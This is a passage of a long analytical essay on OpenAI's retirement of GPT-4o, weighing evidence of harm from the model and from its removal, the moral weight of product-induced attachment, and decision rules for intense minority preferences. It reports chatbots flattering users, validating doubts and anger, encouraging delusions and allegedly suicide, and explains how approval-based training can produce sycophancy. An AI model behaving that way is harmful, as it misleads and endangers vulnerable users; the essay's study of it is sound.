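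OpenAI also left out the rates behind the percentages. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of answers to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. If the 677 answers were split evenly between the models, the first fall would be far too large to be due to chance, but chance could just about explain the second. The first is closer to what we should expect, because OpenAI picked conversations likely to produce bad answers. For the same reason, the rates would not apply to ordinary use.

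In automated scoring of conversations about psychosis and mania, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard only 27% of the time. The clinicians who found an advantage in October were assessing a much-changed model, so their results don't show whether distressed users became any safer when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o on 7 August.

Later replacements also differ in how often they give harmful answers. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 12% of tests about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 29%. The three models ranked in the same order for eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-4o was not part of this comparison, but suppose it would have given harmful answers 30% of the time. Moving users to GPT-5 would then lower the rate by 18 percentage points and moving them to GPT-5.2 would lower it by one point, but moving them to GPT-5.1 would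 raise it by 14. Most people were using GPT-5.2 when GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026.

Some users will not move to the company's replacement. Most of the Soulmate users Banks studied tried to rebuild their companion on another service. The second rate in the formula should therefore be an average over all the retired model's users, including those who move to rival companion apps with weaker safeguards and those who stop using chatbots.

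### An independent comparison

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the campaigners' complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten user messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Keeman and Keeman ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a model built for step-by-step reasoning) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5). Another language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

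Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The gaps were much wider at particular moments. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm in the second and third messages, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8 in that conversation. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

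On this evidence, each model is riskier in some respects, and which is better overall depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. The overall score weights crisis recognition at 30% and safe advice at 20%. GPT-5-mini leads by 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and swapping the two weights would make the models' scores nearly equal.

The result on empathy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All three models scored near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences, and the scoring model may not detect what users noticed. Keeman and Keeman did not check its scores against human clinicians, and the first author's company makes the scoring software. They suggest that GPT-4o's less predictable replies gave users a few memorable moments of understanding. But o4-mini's empathy varied more than GPT-4o's, and it inspired no comparable movement,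 which they attribute to fewer people having talked to it.

The choice of conversations is a more serious limit for estimating harm. None of the 14 conversations deals with delusions, the harm critics most often link to GPT-4o, and none of the six qualities directly measures sycophancy. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so a flattering reply could not draw the user further into a false belief, as it might in real life. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for tests that reflect long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people. Keeman and Keeman list the older model only as GPT-4o in the API, which suggests they tested a 2024 version rather than the one people used in ChatGPT through most of 2025.

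### From answers to outcomes

A bad answer may do no harm because the user ignores it, and a user may come to harm after a long series of answers that each look acceptable. To measure excess harm, researchers would have to follow people who use different models and compare what happens to them.

The closest thing so far to an estimate of harm across a model's users is a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned them at random to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Those who used the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

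However, the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to it more, so the link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that use caused the loneliness. The features they did assign had smaller and more mixed effects. Voice seemed to protect people slightly compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

The trial also can't supply either of the rates in the formula for excess harm. Everyone used GPT-4o, so there was no other model to compare it with, and no group went without a chatbot. The trial was far too small to study severe harm. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, fewer than one person in a group of 981 would, on average, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

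### Lawsuits and collections of cases

The most detailed accounts of severe harm come from people suing OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together 12 lawsuits from several California counties. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), eight of the lawsuits appear in the motion that led to the order, and five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48.

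*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees them, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and OpenAI's position that it is a service would put it outside the strict rules on defective products. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

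In another case, a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' accusations echo earlier claims against Meta.

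Lawsuits can establish things that surveys can't. They can put complete, dated conversations before a court and force a company to hand over internal tests and warnings, which can show what the company knew and when. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to die, the transcript will show it, and one such transcript is enough to prove that the model was capable of it.

It is harder to show what would have happened otherwise. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Mania can lead to a suicide attempt without a chatbot, and it can also cause someone to spend all night talking to one. The model may still have made the difference, and a court may find that it did. But the court would compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had behaved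 properly or designed ChatGPT more safely, whereas estimating excess harm requires comparing GPT-4o with the particular model that replaced it.

*Case Update*, from the plaintiffs' organisation Tech Justice Law, describes the coordinated lawsuits as arising from GPT-4o. Yet a suit the organisation filed in October concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died on or soon after 22 April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after GPT-4o had left the app. If the allegations are true, a later model contributed to his death, so the replacement's rate of harm is above zero and retiring GPT-4o does not prevent every death of this kind.

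Lawsuits also can't show how often harm occurs. About 9 in every 100,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. If that rate held among the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no influence. The 33 lawsuits could cover nearly all the deaths and injuries ChatGPT contributed to or a tiny fraction of them, because most families never read the conversations or find a lawyer.

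The same difficulty affects the case count from the Human Line Project, the support group founded by Etienne Brisson. The group had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, and To Vima reports that most involved GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default for over a year. If GPT-4o handled 80% of the conversations in the period the cases cover, we would expect about 240 of the 300 to involve it even if it were no more dangerous than any other model. The cases would be evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models only if its share of them exceeded its share of use, and the group has not published that comparison.

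Close studies of these cases have the same limit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on conversations from 19 people, some of which were collected through the Human Line Project. All the volunteers who answered the researchers' own survey believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. This is a sensible way to learn how a delusion develops over thousands of messages, but it can't show how many people have similar conversations and come to no harm, or how many would have become delusional without the chatbot.

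### Who was still using GPT-4o

Even a reliable estimate of the harm GPT-4o did in 2024 and early 2025 might not apply to the people who still used it in January 2026. Many earlier users had it only because it was the default, and the few who still chose it differed from them in ways that could raise or lower the rate of harm.

The rate of harm among the remaining users could be higher because vulnerable people had more reason to stay. As people who used GPT-4o to write emails left, those who relied on it for comfort would make up a growing share of users, and they may be more prone to harm.

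The rate of harm among the remaining users could be lower because the people most prone to harm had already left. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. People who react badly to a drug tend to do so early and stop taking it, so those who have taken it for years are mostly people who tolerate it well.

Both things can happen at once. Suppose a model has a million users, 10,000 of them susceptible. Each month it harms a fifth of the remaining susceptible users, and those it harms then leave. After a year, about 700 susceptible users are left. The company then makes a different model the default, and half of these 700 stay with the old model, along with one in 200 of the other users. The old model now has about 5,300 users, of whom 350, or 6.6%, are susceptible, compared with 1% at the start. The chance that a given user is harmed in a month has risen from 0.2% to 1.3%, while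 the number of people harmed each month has fallen from 2,000 to 70.

Depletion probably works less well for chatbots than for drugs. A patient with a rash stops taking the pills, but a person whose delusion the chatbot supports may talk to it more. Brisson's remark that many people are still in their delusion suggests that some of those harmed had not stopped using the chatbot. People can also become susceptible later, after a bereavement or at the start of a manic episode, so depletion is never complete.

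However, OpenAI switched emotional conversations to other models, which should have made the remaining users safer than earlier ones. On balance, the rate of harm per user was probably higher in January 2026 than when GPT-4o was the default, and the total was probably far lower. But this estimate rests on reasoning about who stays and who leaves, and OpenAI's records could easily prove it wrong.

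### Harm from removal

The formula for excess harm compares using one model with using another and leaves out the harm of switching between them. Lampret's warning of suicides suggests that this harm could be severe, and Estrella told the Journal that thousands of people were saying they were alive because of GPT-4o. On its help page for the retirement, OpenAI acknowledged only that such a change "can feel frustrating or disappointing". The company says it had consulted its council of wellbeing experts about how to support users attached to its models.

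These warnings deserve the same treatment as the lawsuits. Estrella's account is evidence that GPT-4o can help a person in a crisis, just as a transcript can be evidence that it can push someone towards death. We can't learn from either how another model would have done in the same conversation, and the clinicians who worked with OpenAI preferred GPT-5's answers about suicide. Both also come from selected groups, since the people GPT-4o failed most badly can't join a campaign to keep it and those it helped have no reason to sue. Campaigners who want the model back and lawyers seeking damages each have a motive to describe the danger in the strongest terms.

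Predictions of suicide after the removal must also account for background rates. Among 400,000 people with the average US suicide rate, about 14 per 100,000 a year, four or five would die by suicide in an ordinary month. Some deaths would follow the retirement of any model with that many users, so a few reports would not show that the retirement was to blame. A doubling would add only four or five deaths, scattered across many countries, and these could go unreported, so a lack of reports would not show that the retirement was harmless. There appears to be no count of deaths or hospital admissions after 13 February 2026.

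The studies of companion apps provide reasonably good indirect evidence that removal causes distress. But posts about suicidal thoughts are a poor guide to how many people act on them. The evidence about removal is therefore much like the evidence about GPT-4o itself, since severe harm to some people is plausible but the rate is unknown. A company that discounts one kind of harm because the evidence is anecdotal should discount the other as well. Anyone who says they may kill themselves needs help at once, whatever the rate.

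Timing makes the two harms different. Harm from keeping a model continues for as long as people use it, while harm from removal comes mostly in the weeks around the loss. If removal seriously harms a fraction d of users, and the model would otherwise have stayed for T years, retirement reduces total harm when:

T × (yearly rate with the old model − yearly rate with the replacement) > d

The number of users multiplies both sides of the comparison, so low use does not change which harm is larger. With the rates of 5 and 3 in 10,000 from the earlier example, a removal that seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 users would within six months prevent as much harm as it caused. But if the company will eventually retire the model, keeping it for now only postpones the harm from removal. Delay then helps only if it gives people time to prepare, or if many of them stop using the model on their own in the meantime.

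OpenAI could have learned a good deal about both harms by removing GPT-4o from a random half of its users on 13 February and from the other half four weeks later, and comparing the two halves during those four weeks. The company would have had to ask people directly how they were, because people might confide less in a model they find cold, and its detector for distressing conversations would then flag fewer of them even if people felt worse. With 200,000 people in each half, only about two in each would probably die by suicide during the four weeks, so the experiment could not have shown whether the warnings about deaths were right.

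## Whether attachment encouraged by the product counts in full

Someone who would grieve for GPT-4o has a strong preference for keeping it, and OpenAI helped create that preference by training the model to give answers people liked. One response is that this attachment should count for less when OpenAI decides whether to retire the model. Another is that OpenAI owes more to people whose attachment it encouraged. These responses are compatible, because how much someone loses is a different question from what the company should do about it.

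### Training on what users like

OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. In the standard version of this method, a second model learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score, r:

probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Suppose flattery raises an answer's score by 0.08. Users would then choose the more flattering answer 52% of the time, a tendency too slight for any of them to notice. But in a million comparisons, chance would rarely move the result more than 0.1 percentage points from 50%, so the preference would be unmistakable in the data. A chatbot can become flattering this way without anyone at the company intending it.

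The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 relied on a cruder measure of approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the launch.

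In this case, users' approval helped cause the fault and then helped hide it. However, the update lasted only a few days, and the people who campaigned for GPT-4o in 2026 had mostly used other versions. The episode shows how a company can train a model to flatter, but not how much of anyone's attachment came from flattery.

### Experiments on flattery and attachment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They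 were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Another 1,605 people, who read a single answer about an imagined conflict, responded in much the same way.

The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot told people they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, since participants often took neutral answers as approval. They also recorded only whether people said they would return.

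For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, of which one agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance, though almost half preferred one of the other two. Those who chose the agreeing chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

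More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned each of 398 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences. The ordinary model was also already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

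A preference formed in one conversation is much weaker than attachment. The best evidence that design can produce attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

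People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and became more interested in AI companionship. But these versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Among all participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

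So a company can increase attachment by design, but design doesn't explain all of it. Average scores for the signs of attachment, except willingness to share personal information, were between about 42 and 50, so a 6-point difference is a modest part of the total. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month even among people with the cold versions. And 45% of participants came to both like and want their chatbot more, nearly twice the share who came to want it more but like it less.

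### The case for discounting

The philosopher Jon Elster gave a classic reason to distrust some preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive because it has adjusted, without the fox choosing or noticing, to what he can get. If all that mattered was satisfying existing preferences, nobody would have a reason to give the fox any grapes, and Elster thinks that conclusion is mistaken.

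A lonely person who finds friendship difficult may decide that people are not worth the trouble and that a chatbot is better company. Her low opinion of people is adaptive in Elster's sense, so it does not prove that she would lose nothing by having only GPT-4o to talk to. But she may be fond of GPT-4o simply because she enjoys talking to it, and that fondness would not be adaptive. If OpenAI induced the fondness to keep her subscribed, the problem would be manipulation, which Elster treats separately.

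His argument can also favour the attached minority. Suppose OpenAI surveyed GPT-4o's former users a year after the retirement and most of them said they no longer missed it. Some would have found something they liked as much, but others would have stopped wanting it because they could not have it. The survey would then understate the second group's loss.

Robert Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends leaving some preferences out of a collective decision. His argument is most persuasive when the reason for leaving a preference out comes from the person's own wishes. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish that she didn't. If we ignore the craving when we decide what would be good for her, we are still respecting something she wants. On this view, a company could discount a user's craving for GPT-4o if the user would rather be free of it, but not merely because the company finds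 the attachment odd.

Many people do have such wishes about their digital habits. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers offered some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on social media and other apps. People could ignore the tool, but 89% used it, and their use of the apps fell by 16%, or 22 minutes a day. Participants would have paid an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. From these and other results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no problems with self-control.

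They also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If chatbots are similar, part of the desire for GPT-4o comes from using it and would fade some time after its removal. The loss would then be shorter, though no less painful at first.

If GPT-4o's devoted users resemble these participants, their hours of use overstate how much they value the model. But people who want to use something less do not necessarily want to lose it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse cost participants about $4.62 each over three weeks, and stress that people can overuse a product and still get a great deal from it. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so discounting everyone's hours by the same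 amount would be wrong for many.

Some people use a product they would prefer did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, users wanted $55 to leave while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $24 to have it switched off for all participants at their university. Many stayed on the app because they were afraid of missing out. Someone who looked only at the $55 would conclude that users benefit from TikTok's existence, when on average they would rather be without it.

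This argument is much weaker for GPT-4o. Hardly anyone talks to a chatbot because their friends do, and one person's conversations do not leave others out. A slower trap could form if people confided in chatbots so much that their friends had nobody to talk to, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, so that one model could contribute very little to it.

A company can discount an attachment because it harms the user, or it can subtract the harm directly, but it should not do both, since that would count the same harm twice. Suppose talking to GPT-4o gives a user 10 units of benefit and causes her 4 units of harm through lost sleep and neglected friendships, for a net benefit of 6. If the company halves the 10 because the attachment is unhealthy and then subtracts the 4, it calculates her net benefit as 1.

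### The case for counting it in full

Nobody chooses the causes of their attachments. We love particular people partly because of where we grew up and who was kind to us. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the psychiatrist Andrew Gerber says that evolution has equipped people to form bonds, including with dogs, and that they also grow attached to cars and houses. People have bred dogs for friendliness over many generations, yet we don't think a dog's death matters less to its owner because of this.

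Unlike a dog breeder, an AI company can change its product every few weeks and see at once which version keeps people talking. This gives it more power to create attachments that serve the company at the user's expense. But this is an objection only to attachments that are bad for the people who have them, so we would have to look at what an attachment does for someone before discounting it.

Many users say their attachment to a chatbot has done them good. Anina Lampret told the Journal, in the report carried by To Vima, that a persona she called Jayce made her feel understood and left her more confident and comfortable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which some users valued ChatGPT's sycophancy as emotional support, and many treated the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. These accounts can be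 true even though Kirk and colleagues found no average benefit. Their study gave chatbots to a cross-section of adults, whereas GPT-4o's remaining users had sought it out, and the average can be zero when some people gain and others lose.

Some of the dependence is practical. The survey that campaigners circulated in December 2025 presented changes to GPT-4o as an accessibility problem. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that neurodivergent users and people shunned by others might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it to keep track of their thoughts. An autistic woman, for example, might use GPT-4o to work out what ambiguous messages from her colleagues mean, and might have spent a year learning how to get reliable answers from it. Its warmth may have first attracted her, but that doesn't make the help less useful. Nobody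 seems to have measured how many disabled users depend on GPT-4o like this, or how well a replacement serves them.

OpenAI also can't easily dismiss these attachments, because it took users' approval as a sign of quality when it trained and launched the model. If it could treat the same approval as suspect when it retired the model, it would keep the subscription fees that attachment brings in without having to answer for the harm of ending it. But counting attachment in full as a reason to keep a model available would also create a bad incentive, because the models that companies had made most habit-forming would be the hardest to retire. A company could avoid both problems if it owed attached users something for their loss, but not necessarily the model itself.

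### Expensive tastes

Philosophers have discussed who should bear a loss like this as the problem of expensive tastes. A society that tried to make everyone equally satisfied with their lives would have to give extra money to anyone who is harder to please. Ronald Dworkin objected to this in 1981 with the example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste and would therefore be entitled to more than his neighbours. Dworkin argued that people should bear the cost of tastes they identify with, because others would have to go without to satisfy them. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he thought were more like handicaps.

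G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that people's responsibility for a taste depends on whether they could have avoided it or could now get rid of it, not on whether they identify with it. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul may be perfectly happy to be someone who loves photography, but Cohen thinks it is unfair for him to be worse off because of this taste if he couldn't help developing it.

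Both philosophers can accept that Paul's frustration is real. They disagree about whether other people should pay to relieve it. A company can make the same distinction by recording an attached user's loss in full and then asking separately who should bear the cost of relieving it.

GPT-4o is an expensive taste if the cost of keeping it available is spread over very few users. On Dworkin's view, someone who wholeheartedly loves the model can't expect other subscribers to pay for it, although she could offer to pay the full cost herself. On Cohen's view, it matters how she came to love it. Someone who opened ChatGPT in 2024 got GPT-4o by default and had little reason to expect to become attached. Someone who first chose it from the menu in January 2026, after months of news about sycophancy and one abrupt removal, had a much better idea of the risk.

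Dworkin and Cohen were asking what members of a society owe one another, not what a seller owes after encouraging an expensive taste, profiting from it and then withdrawing the product. Even if Dworkin is right that other subscribers owe attached users nothing, OpenAI may owe them something for encouraging the attachment, much as someone who encourages another person to rely on them should not let that person down without warning. This obligation is stronger the more the company encouraged the attachment and the less it told users about the risk. It could require long notice or help with the change, but it would not automatically require keeping the model.

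### Would the person still endorse it?

Whether an attachment should count in full as a reason to keep the model could depend on whether the person would still endorse the attachment after learning how the company produced it and what it displaces in their life. The philosopher John Christman has proposed a similar condition for autonomy, under which a desire is a person's own only if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to that process.

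To apply the test, a company would explain to a sample of users that it had trained the model on answers people liked. It would show them how a less flattering model answers some of their past messages, and how many hours they spend talking to the old model. After a few weeks, it would ask whether they were glad to have the attachment and would choose it again. If they said yes, their preference would count in full. If they said they would rather be free of the attachment, their preference would count for less as a reason to keep the model. But on Dworkin's view they would have a stronger claim to help, because they would be suffering from a craving they did not want.

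In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggested that people might stop preferring sycophantic chatbots once they could see the sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

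The warning lowered people's willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. A randomly chosen person who saw no label would be more willing to return than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. A longer warning that also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing did no better. Neither warning made people feel less understood.

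This could mean that people who know about the flattery are content with it. But the warnings also did not detectably reduce people's conviction that they had been right in the conflict, which suggests that the information did not affect whatever was influencing them. A general warning is also much weaker than seeing how another model would have answered your own messages, and people in a single experimental conversation had no attachment to reconsider. Discovering the flattery outside an experiment can have larger effects. In the online discussions, some users who realised that their confidence rested on ChatGPT's flattery lost motivation and began to doubt their work.

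Telling people what an attachment displaces is even harder. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that those with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. These are averages, and no company can tell a particular user what her life would have been like without GPT-4o. For someone who was isolated before she found it, the attachment may have displaced very little.

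Whoever writes the explanation can also influence the answer. A company that wants to retire a model could make its training sound sinister, and a user who has been ridiculed for loving a chatbot might disown the attachment out of embarrassment. An independent group should therefore write the explanation. The company should also ask people who prefer the replacement the same questions, because OpenAI trains its newer models on users' approval too, and questioning only the minority's preferences would be unfair.

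The test is least reliable for people with delusions. If conversations with GPT-4o have convinced a man that he has made a great scientific discovery, he may endorse the attachment because he believes the model is the only one who understands his work. He may also ask GPT-4o whether to trust the company's explanation. His endorsement is then weak evidence that the attachment is good for him.

But a company can't treat every endorsement as a symptom, or nobody could ever pass. It needs evidence of delusion that doesn't depend on the attachment, such as a clinician's assessment or false beliefs about other parts of the person's life. Believing that the model is conscious is not enough. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points out of 100, so the product can encourage this belief too. But philosophers and scientists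 disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. A user whose attachment depends on the idea that GPT-4o loved her back is a hard case, because nobody can yet settle whether she is mistaken.

For someone who is clearly deluded, the company should ask what would be good for him and give less weight to what he says he wants. That will often favour ending his access to the model, but his distress at losing it would still be real, and losing it suddenly might make his condition worse.

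## Decision rules that register strength of preference

Once a company has decided how much each person's loss counts, it needs a rule for weighing that loss against everyone else's gains. Suppose a company with 1,000 users is considering retiring an old model. If it does, 990 users would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from a shorter menu and slightly faster improvement of the model they already use. The other ten are attached to the old model and would each lose 150 units. Assume for now that the old model harms nobody.

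Suppose retiring a model would benefit 990 users by 1 unit each and harm 10 users by 150 units each. The users would vote 990 to 10 to retire it, because a vote counts everyone equally, however much they care. If the company instead added up gains and losses, it would keep the model, since the total loss of 1,500 units is larger than the total gain of 990. But to do this, the company has to know how much each user would gain or lose, which users have good reason to exaggerate.

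### Dahl's intensity problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this conflict in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In *A Rejoinder* (1957), he defined the intensity problem as the question of whether any rule for social decisions can take account of how strongly people feel. His example was a majority that slightly prefers one option and a minority that passionately prefers another.

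Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, give three reasons: intensity is hard to observe, it is hard to decide when a minority is intense enough and a majority indifferent enough, and American constitutional rules have other aims. For example, if any ten users could veto a retirement, the rule would protect ten people who stood to lose a tenth of a unit each as strongly as ten who stood to lose 150.

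Robert Dahl put faith in ordinary politics. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, quotes his view that in the United States any active and legitimate group will probably make itself heard at some stage of a decision. This is more reassuring for people who organise, as GPT-4o's devoted users did, than for people who don't.

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them have mild preferences, but Mr Smith, who is exhausted and has listened to chamber music all afternoon, badly wants them to just sit and chat. Some theorists would say he should get his way, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

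Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should win merely because it is intense, and they complain that Dahl defends favouring intense preferences only on grounds of stability, without an ethical argument. They argue that a group that ignores strong feelings loses the cooperation of the people it overrules. They think a political system can at best help each side predict correctly how the other will react, and they doubt that voters can do this in an election.

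In August 2025, OpenAI failed to foresee how users would react to losing GPT-4o and had to restore it within days. But the trouble users cause a company is a poor guide to how much they have lost, because someone with a mild grievance and a large following can cause far more trouble than someone who grieves in private.

### Rankings and utilities

Much of the theory of voting leaves out strength of preference. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it puts A above B whenever everyone does, its ordering of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person dictates the result.

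*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) notes that Arrow's theorem assumes ordinal preferences, which show what a person prefers but not by how much. Each of the ten attached users ranks keeping the model above removing it, and would submit the same ranking if she stood to lose 0.15 units. Any rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same answer in both cases. Arrow's third condition also rules out inferring intensity from a longer list, for example by assuming that someone who ranks five other options between "keep" and "remove" cares more than someone who ranks the two next to each other.

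Arrow deliberately left out intensity because he thought interpersonal comparisons, which judge whether one person's gain or loss is larger than another's, had no meaning. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's intensity separately doesn't avoid Arrow's result if we still can't compare intensities between people. Dividing all of one user's utilities by 100 would change her loss from 150 to 1.5, and the new numbers would describe her choices just as well.

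John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He measured intensity through choices between gambles. If a user is indifferent between losing GPT-4o for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing every chatbot, then losing every chatbot is ten times as bad on her scale. Harsanyi assumed that each person's choices between gambles are consistent in this way, that society's are too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

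W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

This does not yet justify adding the figures of 1 and 150 as they stand. The theorem allows any weights, even negative ones, although the weights must be positive if society also prefers whatever makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Equal weights require a common scale, which has to come from outside the theorem. We also need to believe that choices between gambles measure wellbeing, but a cautious person may refuse a gamble because she dislikes risk rather than because the loss would be especially bad for her.

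Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to judging society's choices under uncertainty by the same rules as an individual's. If a company could keep a model for only one of two equally attached users, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one, but the expected sum of utilities is the same either way.

In the example, the company should keep the model as long as a unit lost by an attached user counts for more than 0.66 (990/1,500) of a unit gained by anyone else. The company can therefore be moderately wrong about how one person's units compare with another's and still decide correctly, but if it overestimates the minority's losses by a factor of two, it will keep a model it should have retired.

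The company could try to avoid the comparison by rescaling each person's preferences to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, but the scale has to include things that most people care about far more than the choice of chatbot models. If keeping and removing the model are the only outcomes, everyone's stake is 1 and the totals are 990 against 10, the same as majority rule.

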